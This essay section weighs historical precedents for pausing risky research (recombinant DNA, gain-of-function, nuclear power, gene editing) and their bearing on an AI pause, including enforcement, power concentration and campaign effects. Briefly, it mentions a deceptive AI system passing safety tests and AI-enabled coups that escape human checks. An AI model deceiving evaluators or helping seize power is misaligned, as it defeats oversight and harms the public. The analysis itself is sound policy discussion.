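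Most of the reassuring evidence about recombinant DNA came after the moratorium ended. Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Researchers could learn from small experiments because one mistake was unlikely to kill everybody, which may not be true of superintelligence.

In gain-of-function research, scientists make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread more easily. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that scientists paused such work on H5N1 bird flu for a year after two groups made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. Then, in October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous (U.S. government, 2014). It planned to adopt a new policy within a year and then end the pause.

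The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted more than three years. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* replaced it with case-by-case review. The pause was never total, because agency heads could grant exceptions. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH funded some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

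The restriction returned in May 2025, when Trump issued an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says nobody should do certain research "in any circumstance".

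The federal policy on gain-of-function research forbids funding for work that officials classify as dangerous, but borderline projects can still get money after an independent review, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will also consider extending the restrictions to private research. A society of American microbiologists objects that the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

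This history gives the permanence argument some support. Officials missed their deadline both times, and the second restriction was broader than the first. But for more than seven years between the two restrictions, scientists could get funding. The restriction returned after a change of government and a pandemic that many people suspect began in a laboratory, so it wasn't simply a temporary measure that nobody lifted.

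**Nuclear power.** Germany comes closest to the permanent pause that critics fear. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. During those months it decided to close them for good and phase out the rest, and the last three closed in April 2023. However, an earlier government had already agreed to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident, so the moratorium mostly returned Germany to its earlier policy.

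Germany could give up nuclear power because coal, gas, wind and sunlight also produce electricity. Its decision did not stop China from building dozens of reactors. A long national ban on frontier AI would similarly leave other countries free to continue, but the country that stopped might fall much further behind than Germany did. Even old bans can end. In 2025, Belgium repealed a nuclear phase-out law from 2003.

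**Restrictions on cloning and heritable gene editing** are the most durable. California banned human cloning for five years in 1997, the year scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, and made the ban permanent before it expired. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to using edited embryos to start pregnancies. *Trust in Science*, an article about that appeal, notes that some of them had also led the 1974 appeal and treated it as a model. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said nobody should proceed until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus".

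The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 three organisations working on gene and cell therapy called for a moratorium of another ten years. The halt began with no fixed end and has now lasted more than a decade.

The halt on heritable gene editing has lasted partly because most patients lose little from it. *Governing with public engagement* explains that in 1982 an American presidential commission distinguished between changing the cells of a patient's body and making changes that the patient's children would inherit. Doctors can change a patient's cells without making heritable changes, and regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. Couples can also usually avoid passing on an inherited disease by testing embryos. Companies and armies have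 had little reason to break the halt.

### Which precedent fits AI?

*Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, argues that restraint lasts only if people have a substitute, have little to gain by breaking the rules, or depend on something regulators can control, and that AI meets none of these conditions. The article is right about the incentives, but narrower AI could replace some uses of superintelligence, and frontier training currently depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make.

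A worldwide AI pause seems more likely to end than the halt on gene editing, because so many companies and governments would profit from ending it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, similarly thinks humanity would very likely build AGI eventually unless another catastrophe set civilisation back (*Holly Elmore's Shortform*). But we can't estimate a probability from a handful of precedents that people remember partly because they were dramatic.

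Even a small chance of permanence could matter a great deal to someone who accepts the necessity claim. Suppose a pause would reduce the catastrophe probability from 10% to 5%, but might become permanent with probability $q$. Let a successful launch be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a future without advanced AI $v$. If we ignore the cost of a temporary delay, the pause is worthwhile when

$$q < \frac{0.05}{0.95-v}$$

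If a future without advanced AI is worthless, the pause is worthwhile only if $q$, the chance that it becomes permanent, is below about 5%. If that future is half as good as a successful launch, $q$ must be below 11%. If it is 90% as good, the pause is worthwhile even if it is almost certain to become permanent. People who disagree about whether permanence is an unacceptable risk may therefore be disagreeing about how badly humanity needs advanced AI.

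### Would an end date help?

Supporters of a pause can write an expiry date into the law, so that the pause lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. Legislators would then have to reconsider the pause, but they could keep renewing it. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its yearly spending bills to stop regulators from considering trials of heritable gene editing. That ban lapses each year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has repeatedly done so.

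Legislators could make a pause harder to renew, for example by requiring a larger majority each time or capping the number of renewals. But a fixed end date might arrive before anyone knew how to make advanced AI safe. Companies could also spend the pause preparing enormous training runs to start when it ended.

Ending a pause when a condition is met avoids setting an arbitrary date, but the condition must be achievable and someone must decide when it has been met. The 2014 funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and it did end, though two years late. The condition for allowing heritable gene editing was a broad consensus in society, but nobody was responsible for declaring that it existed.

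The prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence might also never end if even a small minority of worried experts could block the scientific consensus it requires. A treaty could instead name a panel, set out what evidence the panel needs, and let it raise the limit on training in steps as developers improve their containment. The rules for recombinant DNA worked roughly like this. But the panel would struggle to write tests that a deceptive system couldn't pass, and a test that is too easy would be worse than no test.

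### Would enforcement create a police state?

Critics fear that whoever enforces a worldwide limit would become dangerous. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes Nora Belrose, who thinks the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny", and Matthew Barnett, who thinks an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state". The article itself argues that stopping AGI needn't lead to dystopia, and points to past growth and innovation that continued in other industries.

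The fear is well founded if the pause is long. A contributor to the forum discussion *Deconfusing Pauses* explains that if the rest of science keeps advancing, AGI becomes easier to build, so enforcers need ever stricter controls. They would support a moratorium lasting years or decades, but only if it eventually ended.

Controls might have to tighten as algorithms and chips improve. The proposed treaty sets its limit at $10^{24}$ training operations, and a good home graphics card can perform perhaps $10^{14}$ useful operations a second. If algorithms and chips keep improving at their recent pace, in a little over six years somebody could spend a month training a model on one home card that is as good as a model that needs $10^{24}$ operations today. If algorithms improved at half that pace, it would take about ten years. These dates could be far too early, because some methods may never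 work on such a small scale. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern it.

At first, though, inspectors would monitor data centres rather than people, because hardly anyone owns enough chips to come under the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants for decades without monitoring ordinary households. A pause of a few years on the largest training runs could probably work in much the same way.

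Restricting research is more worrying, because it means controlling what people may study and publish. American law has kept nuclear weapons designs secret since 1946, even those that private citizens work out for themselves, and the United States has remained a democracy. But this precedent is only partial, because few people have reason to design a nuclear weapon, while a huge number of researchers and programmers work on AI and share their methods openly. Policing them for decades would be far more intrusive.

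### Who would control AI during a pause?

A pause could also concentrate power by leaving advanced AI with whoever is exempt. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could make it easier for leaders to use AI in a coup. A government might license a few companies to continue because they seem responsible. The law would then protect those companies' lead by requiring their rivals to stop.

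A pause without exemptions might make power less concentrated. If nobody may train a model above some limit, the companies behind the leaders can catch up to that limit. The best openly available models are not far behind, so a year's halt could spread existing abilities much more widely. This would reduce the leading companies' power but also give criminals better tools.

Continuing without a pause could also concentrate power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey them. Someone who controlled sufficiently advanced AI could do without these people. A company that automated its AI research might also pull so far ahead that nobody could check its power. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this, because one competitor can still outpace the rest.

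Enforcing a pause seems less dangerous than such a race if the pause lasts a few years and covers armies as well as companies. The comparison is much less clear for a prohibition lasting generations, because the enforcers would need more power each decade and there might be nobody who could remove them.

### Do campaigns for a pause backfire?

Some of the harms on Bostrom's list could come from the campaign itself. People might divide into hostile camps, a few activists might turn violent, and warnings that didn't come true might discredit everyone who made them. Politicians might respond with rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger.

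The evidence on polarisation from 2025 is fairly reassuring. The Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama on national security. Trump's hostility in 2026 to a slowdown could still make it a partisan issue. Policy might then change sharply with the party in power, as it has for gain-of-function research.

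A campaign that says a company may kill everyone can attract people who think violence is justified. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. But researchers who oppose a pause also warn of extinction, so it is hard to blame the threat on the demand for a pause in particular.

Discredited warnings have been less of a problem so far, since employees of frontier companies made their own appeal in 2026 even though the 2023 letter had failed.

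Bostrom also fears that a push for a pause would unite the industry against it. But Andreessen's firm helped start a political fund whose first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. This suggests that part of the industry would have fought rules much milder than a pause anyway. But Amodei and Altman moved towards the campaigners in 2026.

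The worry about weak regulation has more support. California's 2025 law on frontier AI mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the White House accord of 2026 is voluntary. A company could follow both and still build a dangerous system. But campaigners for a pause didn't design either measure, and without their pressure politicians might have done less. Bostrom accepts that a failed call for a pause can do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look moderate by comparison. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute about seven months after the 2023 letter, though the success of ChatGPT was probably a bigger reason for that decision.
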